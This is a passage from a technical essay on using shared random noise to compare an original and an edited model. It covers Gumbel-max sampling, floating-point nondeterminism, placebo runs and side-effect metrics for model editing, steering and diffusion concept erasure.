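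Klein and colleagues had already built a version of this into Starsim, a program for simulating diseases. Every kind of decision has its own stream of random numbers, which moves to a fixed new starting point at each time step. Within a stream, each person has a numbered slot and always takes the random number in that slot. When two people meet, the program combines a random number from each, so the arrival of a third person doesn't change the result.

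They compared this with a single central generator. Both methods used the same seeds with and without the intervention, so the savings below come from alignment alone.

| Simulated intervention | Reduction in runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Vaccine, 5% of people covered | More than 10-fold |
| Vaccine, 90% covered | About 20% |
| Preventing severe bleeding after birth, 10% covered, effect on mothers' deaths | 38-fold |
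| The same, 90% covered | 3-fold |
| Circumcision against HIV, infections averted after 5 years | 24-fold |
| The same, after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

Alignment helps most when the intervention affects few people and has had little time to spread. This suggests that it should help when testing a small edit to a language model, but less when comparing long texts.

### When a word moves

A language model that uses Gumbel-max sampling draws one set of noise values per position, so the same seed gives both versions the same noise at each position, unlike in the epidemic program. But the same word can appear at different positions. If the original model writes "The museum opened in 1793." and the edited model writes "The museum first opened in 1793.", then "opened" and the words after it come one position later in the edited version and are sampled with different noise.

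| Noise set | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | museum | museum |
| 3 | opened | first |
| 4 | in | opened |
| 5 | 1793 | in |
| 6 | . | 1793 |

After "first", every word uses the noise that belonged to the following word in the original text. Suppose each year is one token, and both models give 1793 a probability of 0.6 and 1789 a probability of 0.4. They would always write the same year if the noise were aligned, but with the noise shifted by one place, they write different years 48% of the time. The evaluator may then report that the edit damaged the model's knowledge of history.

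Misalignment can also spread from one text to another when a program answers several prompts at once from a single generator, because an answer that ends early may change which random numbers the others receive. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, avoids this in its deterministic mode. According to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), it computes the Gumbel noise from the seed with a hash function, the kind of scrambling function that event-keyed noise requires.

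*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much alignment matters for agents. Its method, TWICE, helps train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. To work out how much one decision, such as a search query, contributed to the result, TWICE replaces that decision and reruns the rest of the episode with the original noise. The search engine and the grading are deterministic, so the noise and the decisions determine everything that follows.

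TWICE keys each token's noise by episode, turn, line and position within the line. If the replacement query is three words longer, the next turn still begins with the same noise in both runs. If two versions of a line fall out of alignment, their noise matches again from the start of the next line. Keying the noise this way adds about 2% to generation time.

Surio and colleagues checked 1,036 decisions by a 3-billion-parameter model, estimating the true effect of each from 128 further runs. Among decisions with a true effect of at least 0.05, an earlier method that reruns the episode with fresh noise counted a helpful decision as harmful, or the reverse, in 21.7% of cases. TWICE did so in 6.9%. The two methods also choose which decisions to rerun differently, so the fairest comparison is between versions of TWICE that differ only in their noise.

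| How the rerun gets its noise | Variance removed by pairing | Credit with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 2% | 20.4% |
| One seed per episode | 29% | 14.8% |
| Keys without the line | 49% | 8.6% |
| Keys with turn, line and position | 57% | 6.9% |
| Keys based on the preceding words | 61% | 6.1% |

Using one seed per episode, which is what most people mean by "the same seed", gives only about half the benefit of good alignment. This result should carry over only partly to edited models, because the two runs in this study differed in a single decision and then continued with the same weights, whereas an edited model can depart from the original at any token. Pairing also helped less for decisions with larger effects, removing 72% of the variance for decisions with almost no effect and 21% for those with effects above 0.4.

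### The same event in two different sentences

Event-keyed noise requires someone to decide which events in the two runs are the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who has an appointment with an infectious healthcare worker. In the other run that worker is absent, and an equally infectious colleague takes the appointment. If the noise is keyed to the appointment, the patient gets the same random draw in both runs. If it is keyed to the pair of people, the new worker brings a new draw, and the comparison can't show whether this particular patient would have caught the disease, though averages over many patients are still meaningful.

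Both choices are coherent. The first assumes that the simulation already includes everything about the worker that affects the risk, so workers are otherwise interchangeable. Buffalo and colleagues consider the choice a scientific assumption that no software can make automatically. They compare it to the philosophical debate about what makes someone in one possible world the same person as someone in another.

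The same question arises for text, where there is less basis for an answer. Under TWICE's keys, the fourth token of the second line counts as the same event in both runs, whatever the line is about. This works well for an agent, whose turns have similar roles, and it should work for a form in which each line is a separate answer. It is hard to defend for an essay. If the original model describes a walk along the Seine and the edited model describes the Tiber, the fourth token of the second line may be a verb in one run and a comma in the other.

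Keys based on the preceding words treat "the word after *opened in*" as one event wherever it occurs, which would fix the museum example. They also removed the most variance in the table above. But an edit changes the preceding words, so these keys break the rule that the intervention shouldn't affect the key. Also, when a phrase recurs within a text, its noise recurs and favours the same continuation, so the model no longer draws from its own distribution. Surio and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most the chance that some key repeats during a run. They found that agents trained this way did slightly worse, despite the tighter pairing.

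The choice is simpler for the company that wants to know whether an edit would have prevented a failure in its logs. It has to use its own program's keys, just as it has to use its own sampler. If the program assigns noise by position, a moved word gets different noise, and the comparison should include that effect.

### Rounding, batches and hardware

Even with perfect alignment, two runs of one unchanged model can produce different texts because computers round, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 can represent numbers only in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result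 that rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next.

A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions, and their order depends on how the graphics processor divides up the work. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab explained that the order changes mainly because the load on the server changes. A server groups requests from different users into *batches*, whose size depends on how many requests arrive. The *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation, split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a model's logits. Willison (2025) reports that many people had blamed processor cores that finish at unpredictable times, but according to the company, a typical pass through a language model contains hardly any operations for which this matters.

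An edit can cause this by itself. If the edited model writes shorter answers, its requests leave the batch earlier, so the batch shrinks at different times and the remaining prompts go through slightly different arithmetic. As with the zero-efficacy vaccine, the intervention affects outputs through a route unrelated to its purpose.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the arithmetic affects results. They ran four models under twelve configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The temperature was zero, so there was no sampling noise. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems,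 the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

They also recorded the *divergence index*, the position of the first token at which answers to the same question differ. In BF16, more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged, often early. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% did, usually much later. In one example, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the answers continued from different words.

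Sampling with a fixed seed is vulnerable in the same way, because Gumbel-max also picks the largest of several sums and a tiny shift can change which is largest. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each test question 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions and recorded the token probabilities. Rounding moved the probabilities noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. With two possible tokens, the reason is easy to calculate. A small change δ in the gap between the logits changes the probability p by about

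p(1 − p)δ

For a δ of 0.02, this is 0.005 when p is 0.5 and 0.0002 when p is 0.99. Rounding is therefore most likely to change a token where the model is undecided, which is also where a real edit is most likely to show.

A single mismatched token can make the rest of an answer diverge from its pair. Gond and colleagues generated 350 answers of 512 tokens each, first one at a time and then again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens usually matched, and some answers matched completely, but after the first mismatch most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. The earlier finding by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues that more than 98% of tokens match on recomputation still allows several mismatches in 512 tokens.

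The evidence conflicts on which settings are safest. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. An evaluator would do better to give both models the same batch size and hardware than to look for a safe setting.

### What exact repetition costs

The most direct remedy is more precise arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in 32-bit numbers roughly doubles its memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

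Thinking Machines Lab proposed *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Both vLLM and SGLang now offer them. They are slower because they give up optimizations for particular batch sizes. *LLM-42* reports that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a similar figure, about 34%, from SGLang's developers. The slowdown affects everyone sharing the server. When one request in a group of eleven had to be exactly repeatable, the whole group's speed dropped from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

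Several systems from 2026 try to reduce this cost:

- LLM-42 itself generates tokens with ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size and discards everything after the first mismatch. In the test with eleven requests it reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed exact repetition, it had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape. Most standard kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the shape stays the same.
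- *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the requests being compared and leaves the kernels alone.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with batch-invariant kernels built in from the start, at a cost its developers call minimal.

Switching on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical logits. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if, for a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampler state, every run gives exactly the same logits at every position. vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode both failed this standard because their logits changed with other features of the server, such as whether it reused work from an earlier prompt.

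Most evaluators can avoid these drawbacks because they choose when and where to run their tests. They can use one machine, put the same prompts in the same batches for both models, and keep each batch the same shape by padding it when an answer ends. Someone who uses a model through a company's online service can't control these things, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove this kind of variation there.

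### Which results survive poor alignment

Misaligned noise reduces precision but does not bias an average. Surio and colleagues prove this for noise aligned well or badly, provided no key repeats within a run. In one test they replaced each retrieved passage at random 30% of the time, and pairing then removed 36% of the variance instead of 57%.

Rounding is slightly different because it changes the probabilities themselves. If the original model always runs on one type of processor and the edited model on another, the average difference includes the effect of the hardware, and more seeds won't remove it. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each MATH500 question at a temperature of 0.7 in each of six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy across configurations was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. That much variation is harmless when an edit lowers accuracy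 by ten points, but not when testing whether it lowers accuracy by half a point.

Statements about single pairs of runs are unreliable when the noise is not aligned. In HIV simulations by Klein and colleagues, a central random number generator and aligned noise gave visually indistinguishable curves for HIV prevalence. With the central generator, however, many individual pairs appeared to show that continuing the circumcision programme caused infections. With aligned noise, very few did, and those few came from chains of events within the simulation that a researcher could trace.

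For an edited language model, the equivalent claim is that the edit turned this right answer wrong. If the noise became misaligned between the two runs or the rounding changed before the answer, the pair doesn't support that claim. Counts built from single pairs, such as the share of outputs that changed, have the same problem and will usually be too high for a small edit.

### Placebo runs

An evaluator can find out how much the outputs differ for no good reason by making a *placebo run*, a paired run with a change that should do nothing. Different placebos catch different faults:

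- Running the original model twice with the same seed, machine and batches tests whether the seed controls all the randomness.
- Rerunning it on the hardware and in the batches planned for the edited model tests the effect of rounding.
- Applying an empty edit with the real editing code, such as a steering vector multiplied by zero, tests the code. It would reveal, for example, that the code saves the weights at lower precision.
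- Making the program discard one random number partway through a text tests alignment. This is the zero-efficacy vaccine again: with an ordinary generator the rest of the text may change, and with event-keyed noise it should stay the same.

Any difference in a placebo run is a fault, and how often this happens limits what the real comparison can show. Suppose 8% of outputs change when the evaluator reruns the original model under the edited model's conditions, and 30% change when the edited model runs under those conditions. If both models had run under identical conditions, between 22% and 38% of outputs would have differed. The lower limit is the difference between the two rates, and the upper limit is their sum. The true figure could be above 22% because some outputs may have changed for both reasons, or rounding may have cancelled a change that the edit made.

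Passing a placebo run is weaker evidence than failing one. If none of 300 pairs differ, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of spurious differences is below about 1%, but only under the placebo's conditions, which the real edit may change. Buffalo and colleagues point out that identical outcomes don't prove a program execution-invariant, and their epidemic program is an example. It represents the vaccine by lowering a person's risk of infection, without drawing an extra random number, so a placebo run with efficacy set to zero changes nothing and passes. When efficacy is above zero and the vaccine prevents an infection, the program skips the draw for that person's incubation period, and everyone later in the list gets the wrong random number.

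An empty edit to a language model can't reveal this problem either. It changes no words, so the two texts stay the same length and nothing shifts the noise out of alignment. Discarding a random number tests for misalignment directly, but it can't show whether the matched events correspond. Keys based on position would pass that test even if the fourth token were a verb in one text and a comma in the other.

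## What paired text shows about side effects

When the noise is aligned and a placebo run shows no differences, any remaining difference between two paired texts must come from the intervention. An evaluator might then measure side effects by how much the texts differ, reasoning that an edit that changes more text has done more damage. Ravfogel and colleagues use paired texts this way.

### Edits tested on unrelated text

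They worked with GPT2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA3-8b, from 2024. They tested these interventions:

- MEMIT is a method of knowledge editing. It changes the weights in several middle layers so that a phrase such as "the Louvre" calls up a new fact, and tries to disturb other stored facts as little as possible. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
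- Steering shifted the models' activations, in one case to make the model more honest and in another to change the gender of the people it described.
- Instruction tuning had already produced versions of the models that follow requests, and Ravfogel and colleagues compared these with the base models.

The test for side effects used 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings, each up to 25 tokens long. Hindsight sampling recovered noise that would have made the original model produce each continuation, and that noise was then replayed through the changed model. Text about a railway or a cricketer is unrelated to the Louvre, so a perfectly targeted edit would leave it unchanged.

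Ravfogel and colleagues measured the change by edit distance, normalized for length, and found a distance of 10 to 15% for the MEMIT edits. They conclude that common intervention techniques have considerable unwanted side effects.

This conclusion is easiest to apply to MEMIT, because an edit to one fact has a narrow purpose. Instruction tuning is supposed to change how a model writes in general, so if the tuned model continues a Wikipedia article in a plainer style, its developers may have wanted that change. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of steering towards honesty, since an honest model might well hedge a doubtful claim about a cricketer.

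The study also includes 75 sentences about the Louvre, which the edit was meant to move from Paris to Rome. It moved 54.6% of them, though with so few sentences that figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. A sentence that stayed in Paris is a failure of the edit, not a side effect. Edit distance gives these failures the best scores because their text may not have changed at all.

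Some changes within the affected sentences are harder to classify. Suppose the original text places the Louvre in Paris, on the Seine, and dates its opening to 1793. If the edited version places it in Rome, on the Tiber, the new river follows from the new city, so most people would count it as part of the edit. If the date also changes to 1820, that looks like a side effect. But the model may have produced 1820 because it had just written "Rome", in which case the edit changed the date only by changing an earlier word.

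### How one changed word spreads

Once one token changes, later tokens may differ even where the edit itself would have changed nothing. The models' probabilities determine how quickly this happens.

Let e be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions at any position, as long as the texts still match. As Daliri and colleagues showed, Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise then picks the same token with probability at least (1 − e)/(1 + e). Each position has fresh noise, so after any matching stretch of text the next token again matches with at least this probability. Multiplying over L positions gives

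P(the first L tokens all match) ≥ ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^L

Surio and colleagues state this result for agents, but the same argument applies to two models that differ by an edit. For small e, the right-hand side is close to exp(−2eL), so doubling the length of the text changes it as much as doubling the edit's effect on each token.

The bound gives a minimum rate of agreement, and the true rate may be higher. If the distributions differ by exactly e at every position, no coupling can make a token match with probability above 1 − e, so the chance that L tokens match is at most (1 − e)^L. The table shows both limits for e = 0.01, where the edit moves 1% of the probability at every token. The last column gives the average share of the text that comes at or after the first changed token.

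| Length in tokens | Texts that match completely, at least | Texts that match completely, at most | Share of text from the first change onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61% | 78% | 12–22% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 37–57% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 80–90% |

An edit with the same small effect on every token appears to change an eighth to a fifth of a short continuation and nearly all of a long one. Two evaluators who report distances of 12% and 85% may have tested the same edit on texts of different lengths.

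The 10 to 15% that Ravfogel and colleagues found for MEMIT is consistent with this. If everything after the first change counts as different, changing a token at about one position in a hundred is enough to produce a distance of that size in 25-token texts. The real rate would be somewhat higher, because even unrelated English texts share many letters and some sequences of words, so their edit distance is below 100%. Still, most of the difference probably comes from words that follow a change rather than from changes the edit made directly.

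Real edits don't affect every token equally. Near the end of a familiar name, both models put almost all their probability on the same next token, so they nearly always produce it. At the start of a sentence, many words are possible, and a small shift in probability can change which one is sampled. The bound still applies if each position has its own value of e, and the chance of a complete match is then at least about exp(−2 × the sum of those values). A 25-token text in which the edit moves 10% of the probability at two positions and nothing elsewhere is roughly as likely to match as one in which it moves 0.8% at every position.

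Experiments confirm that differences accumulate, though not always to the same extent. The answers that Gond and colleagues compared rarely matched again after a rounding error had changed one token. Surio and colleagues report that shared noise produces less correlation between runs when the continuations are long or the temperature is high. In the captain story that Chatzi and colleagues replayed, however, the plot stayed the same for some time after the name changed. Shared noise can make two texts match again if the replacement word has as many tokens as the original and matters little for what follows.

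### Changed pairs between nearly identical models

A count of changed texts can mislead for a second reason, even when one changed token has no influence on the next. For example, a form might have 25 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The original model answers yes to each with probability 0.60, and the edited model with probability 0.61. With shared noise, 1% of the answers change from no to yes and none change from yes to no.

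The chance that all 25 answers match is 0.99^25, or 78%, so 22% of the completed forms differ. But the total variation distance between the models' distributions over whole forms is only about 4%, because the edit raises the average number of yes answers on a form by just 0.25, while the standard deviation is about 2.4. A different coupling would therefore leave about 96% of the forms identical.

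| | 25 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that differ under shared noise | 22% | 99% |
| Smallest share that must differ under any coupling | 4% | 18% |
| Best possible chance of telling from one form which model completed it | 52% | 59% |

With 500 questions, nearly every pair of forms differs, yet someone who sees a single form can do little better than guess which model completed it. On the distributional view, the share of changed texts is therefore a poor measure of how much an edit matters to users. Sampling one token at a time with shared noise usually leaves each token unchanged, but it does not leave the whole text unchanged as often as possible.

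Someone who holds the counterfactual view can answer that the program would have filled in 22% of these forms differently, and that every difference was a no that became a yes. Across 500 pairs of 25-question forms, the evaluator would expect about 125 changed answers, all in that direction. With independent noise, the expected difference in the average number of yes answers would be only 1.6 standard errors, and the evaluator might well conclude that the edit had done nothing. Pairing therefore makes a small shift easy to detect, but an evaluator who only counts changed forms can easily exaggerate its size.

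### Giving the distance a scale

A distance of 12% is hard to interpret without knowing what distance to expect from no edit, a complete redraw, or some other disturbance of the model. An evaluator can measure all of these.

A placebo run replays the same noise through the unchanged model to give a baseline for the distance between texts. In the design that Ravfogel and colleagues used, hindsight sampling chooses noise that makes each original token win, so the placebo run must return the original text, and the distance is zero apart from rounding errors and bugs. When the edited model replays the noise, it has the same text and noise as the original model at the first changed token. With matching arithmetic, the change therefore proves that the intervention altered the probabilities there, which is a real strength of the method. But it is unsurprising that a change to the weights slightly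 alters the probabilities for unrelated text, so the open question is how large the alteration is.

The distance between two independent samples from the original model gives the other end of the scale, because those samples differ only by chance. If independent continuations of a Wikipedia opening differ by 75% on average, a text from the edited model that differs from the original by 12% has moved about a sixth of the way from an exact copy to an independent sample. If the opening nearly determines what follows, and independent samples differ by only 20%, the same 12% is more than half of the way. The fresh-noise continuations of Chatzi and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

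The edited model's text can also differ more from the original text than a fresh sample from the original model would. This is a warning sign that the edited model may write in a different way altogether, for instance by repeating itself or stopping early.

The remaining comparison is with a random change of equal size. For MEMIT, the evaluator could add random numbers to the same weight matrices, scaled so that the total change is as large as the edit's. For steering, the evaluator could add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random change also moves unrelated text by about 12%, the distance mainly reflects the size of the change and reveals little about the effect of moving the Louvre. If the random change moves it by only 2%, most of the effect comes from the edit's content or direction.

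Comparing the edit with a random change of equal size may not be fair. The edit is designed to change what the model writes, while the random change may fall largely on directions in which the model's activations hardly vary. It could then have little effect on any text, which would make MEMIT's side effects look large by comparison. Testing several random changes, including some chosen to be as effective as the edit on a separate set of texts, would show whether the result depends on how the random change is chosen.

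The 10 to 15% figure compares original texts with edited ones, and the only one of these reference points it includes is the zero built into hindsight sampling. The figure is good evidence that the MEMIT edits affected text about other subjects. On its own, it can't show whether the effect was large, or whether any other change of the same size to those layers would have had the same effect.

### Where the texts first differ

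Several other measures avoid some of the problems with edit distance. One is the position of the first difference, which Yuan and colleagues call the divergence index. Both runs have the same context up to that point, so the first changed token is the only one the evaluator can attribute to the edit without accounting for differences in earlier words.

The evaluator can also use the positions to estimate how often the edit changes a token directly. The estimate is the number of texts that diverge divided by the number of tokens compared, counting each text up to and including its first difference, or to its end if there is none. If 111 of 500 continuations diverge and the evaluator compared 11,100 tokens in total, the edit changed about 1% of the tokens that followed identical text. Unlike edit distance, this rate should stay roughly the same for longer texts, provided the edit affects early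 and late tokens alike.

With recorded or recovered noise, an evaluator can learn more from each text by resetting the context at every position. The evaluator gives the edited model the original text so far, adds the original noise, and notes which token it would choose. That choice does not carry over to the next position. If 1% of tokens change directly, a 25-token text contains 0.25 direct changes on average, while an ordinary replay has about three tokens at or after the first difference. For a 500-token text, the averages are five direct changes and about 400 tokens at or after the first difference.

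Neither count takes account of meaning. Here are two possible edited versions of "The museum opened in 1793.", with each word, number and full stop treated as one token:

| | "The museum opened in 1789." | "The museum first opened in 1793." |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in characters | 2 | 6 |
| Normalized by the longer text | 8% | 19% |
| First different token | Fifth | Third |
| Effect on the claim | The date is different | None |

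Both edit distance and the first difference rank the harmless version as worse. Such cases may partly cancel out over many texts, but there is no reason to expect harmless and harmful changes to be equally common for every edit. An edit that makes a model slightly wordier could score badly without changing any of the facts it states.

### Comparing probabilities on fixed text

An evaluator with access to both models can skip the sampling and compare next-token probabilities directly. Both models read the same fixed text, and at each position the evaluator measures how far apart their distributions are. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

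KL(p, q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here p is the original model's distribution and q is the edited model's. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal. It is 0.60 for the edit in the invented Louvre example, and 0.0002 for a yes-or-no answer whose probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61.

If the original model wrote the fixed texts, adding up the divergence at every position and averaging over texts gives the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. A changed word therefore can't inflate the result by changing the words after it. In the form with 25 questions, the total is 25 × 0.0002, or about 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.05 here. So the evaluator would learn, without generating any pairs, that the two models' completed forms overlap by at least 95% (the true figure is 96%).

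Unlike edit distance and the position of the first difference, the measure also does not depend on the coupling.

Measuring divergence on fixed text can also miss side effects, because the edited model may behave worst in texts that the original would never write. For example, if an edit makes a model likely to fall into endless repetition once it has repeated a phrase, the original model's texts will seldom contain the repeated phrase. The evaluator can cover this case by also measuring the divergence on texts written by the edited model. The two averages may differ, so both are worth reporting.

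An average over positions can also hide a rare but serious change. Suppose the edit raises the probability of starting a dangerous instruction from one in a million to one in a thousand. The divergence at that position is about 0.001, roughly the total from five yes-or-no answers that each moved by one percentage point. Few pairs would reveal the change either, since only about one draw in a thousand would differ. To detect it, an evaluator has to look up that probability directly or test prompts on which the behaviour is more likely.

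### Judging the meaning and the outcome

The most direct way to learn whether a difference matters is to have a person or another model read both texts. A judge can tell that "first opened" and "opened" make the same claim, and that 1793 and 1789 do not. For open-ended text, the judge also has to deal with the spread of differences. If the original model's continuation about a cricketer describes his childhood and the edited model's describes his first match, the meaning has changed completely, but both may be true and equally well written.

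It helps to ask the judge a narrower question, such as whether the second text contains a factual error that the first does not, and then to ask the reverse. Some of the pairs should be two independent samples from the original model, unlabelled and mixed in with the rest. If the judge finds a new error in 9% of these pairs and in 11% of the pairs with edited text, most of the errors would have appeared without the edit. The judge may also favour longer texts or whichever text comes first, and randomising the order balances out the second bias.

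When a task has a right answer, the evaluator can score the outcome and ignore the wording. Surio and colleagues reran agents' episodes with one decision replaced and the noise unchanged. The two final answers received the same score in 71% of pairs, compared with 48% for an earlier method that used fresh noise. The text of the two runs must have differed in most of these cases, at least where the agent had made a different decision, but this often didn't affect the score.

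When a replacement search query was worded differently but retrieved exactly the same documents as the original, the final scores differed in only 4.1% of pairs. Edit distance would count the new wording as a change every time. For an edited agent, comparing the documents it retrieved and the answer it gave would likely be more informative than comparing every word it wrote along the way.

Scores can also show whether a side effect is harmful or helpful, and here pairing can reduce the number of runs a great deal. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Surio and colleagues prove that

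J = 6 log(1/δ) / Δ

pairs, rounded up, are enough to identify the better alternative with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Δ is the difference between the two success rates, log is the natural logarithm, and the result holds when changes in the opposite direction are no more common than Δ itself. If an edit lowers accuracy by two percentage points, about 900 pairs give a 95% chance of getting the direction right. For a loss of one point, about 1,800 are enough. With independent noise, the number needed grows with 1/Δ², so halving the loss makes it about four times as large.

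The formula does not apply to an edit that breaks 5% of answers and repairs 4%, because the opposite changes, here the repairs, are four times as common as the net loss of one percentage point. The evaluator would need more pairs to tell whether the edit helps or hurts overall. An average could also make such an edit look harmless even though it changed 9% of the answers. Reporting losses and gains separately, along with the sampler, avoids this.

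### Older models and more certain ones

GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b are far behind current models, and their distances can't be assumed to carry over, because how often shared noise selects a different token depends on how certain the model already was as well as on the edit. A small change in the logits matters most where the model is undecided. If the gap between two tokens' logits changes by 0.1, a token with probability 0.60 moves by 2.4 percentage points, while one with probability 0.99 moves by only 0.1. An edit that changes the logits equally in two models will therefore change more text in the less certain one.

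Surio and colleagues observed something similar while training a single model. A second decision drawn from the agent at the same point matched the first token for token in 5.2% of cases early in training and 29.4% later. Among pairs that differed, the correlation between outcomes under shared noise rose from 0.48 to 0.61. They attribute the rise to the trained agent reacting less to small changes in its context.

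Instruction tuning, and other training that rewards particular answers, often concentrates a model's next-token probability on fewer tokens. If an evaluator applies the same factual edit to a base model and its tuned version, the tuned version may show a smaller edit distance simply because this concentration makes its tokens harder to change. Dividing each model's edit distance by the distance between two of its independent samples partly corrects for this, since concentrated probabilities also make independent samples more similar.

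Later studies of interventions have added measures that are easier to interpret than the raw distance. Rinberg and colleagues, for example, found that unlearning did the most damage to nearby topics. A pattern like this would show up in Ravfogel and colleagues' Wikipedia continuations only if someone sorted them by subject. A distance of 12% across 500 openings could come from small changes to nearly all of them, or from large changes to a few dozen about museums, France or Italy, which would suggest a very different fault in the edit.

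## What matched seeds show about image models with a concept removed

An image model and its edited copy often produce pictures with the same layout when given the same prompt and seed, so an evaluator can compare the two to see what the edit changed. Paired text diverges more easily because one changed token can redirect everything after it. Researchers who remove concepts from image models use these image pairs as evidence of side effects.

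### What the seed fixes in a diffusion model

Many image generators are *diffusion models*. Developers train one by adding random noise to real pictures and having a neural network estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it gradually. The prompt influences each step of this removal. Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that most of the studies below use, removes the noise from a compressed version of the picture, then converts the result to pixels.

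Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, write a step as

x_{t+1} = x_t + h_t u_t(x_t) + σ_t z_t

Here x_t is the unfinished picture, u_t is the direction in which the network moves it, and h_t is the size of the move. The last term adds fresh random noise z_t, scaled by σ_t. Some samplers, such as the standard form of DDIM, add no noise after the start, so the seed fixes only the starting noise x_0. With other samplers, the seed also fixes the noise at every step.

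Emmerling and colleagues measured whether the starting noise or the noise added at each step matters more. They generated pictures in 250 steps with two existing networks trained on different photographs of faces, and repeated each comparison 100 times. They compared pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the networks shared the added noise, the similarity was 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noise. When the added noise differed, the similarity was 0.02. An evaluator who uses a sampler like this one and saves only the starting noise is therefore comparing independent samples, probably without noticing. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing both kinds of noise before comparing models.

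Noise is easier to keep aligned in image models than in text or a simulated epidemic, because the program draws the same number of random values at every step, whatever the picture looks like. Two runs from the same seed therefore get the same values at each step, as long as they use the same sampler, picture size and number of steps.

### Why similar models draw similar pictures

Matched seeds are useful for comparing models because different models usually turn the same noise into similar pictures, a finding that *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) calls *seed consistency*. In its experiments, separately trained models of small images produced nearly indistinguishable pictures from the same seed, and different versions of Stable Diffusion produced more similar pictures with a fixed seed than with independent ones. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion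 Models* (2023) reports close agreement among seven models with different training procedures, all using samplers that add no noise after the start.

Much of the explanation turns out to be simple. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks of two designs on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, the networks drew faces that resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training pictures, so memorised photographs can't explain the match. A far simpler model that uses only the average picture and the way pixels vary together predicted much of the result. In this simple model, each broad feature of a picture, such as the lightness of the background, is approximately

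feature = μ + s z

where μ is the feature's average in the training pictures, s is its standard deviation, and z is the part of the starting noise that corresponds to it. Two large samples of faces have nearly the same μ and s. With invented values of 0.50 and 0.20, a noise value of 1.2 gives a lightness of 0.74. If an edit changes the values to 0.51 and 0.21, the same noise gives 0.76. The background becomes slightly lighter and everything else can stay where it was. A language model has no equivalent of "slightly lighter", because it must emit either the same token or another one.

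When Wang and colleagues divided the training pictures so that the averages or the variation differed between the two sets, the networks' outputs matched much less closely. The network's design also matters. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes networks with slightly different designs that learned from the same 1,000 faces but produced different pictures from the same noise. An edited model has the design and most of the weights of the original, so its pictures should match the original's more closely than a separately trained model's would, at least after a light edit.

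Image generation is also more sensitive to small changes at some steps than at others. Emmerling and colleagues replaced the added noise in one fifth of the steps at a time. The final face changed more when they replaced a middle fifth, where a rough face exists but its identity is not yet settled, than when they replaced the first or last. An edit that slightly changes what the model does in those middle steps could therefore lead to a different face. This means a completely different picture does not prove that the edit was large, though this seems to be less of a problem for images than for long texts.

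### The usual test for concept removal

Most researchers call concept removal in image models *concept erasure*. They often remove nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. Some methods fine-tune the network. Others calculate a direct change to its cross-attention weights, which connect words in the prompt with parts of the picture. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that both kinds of method usually redirect the unwanted concept to a fixed replacement, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

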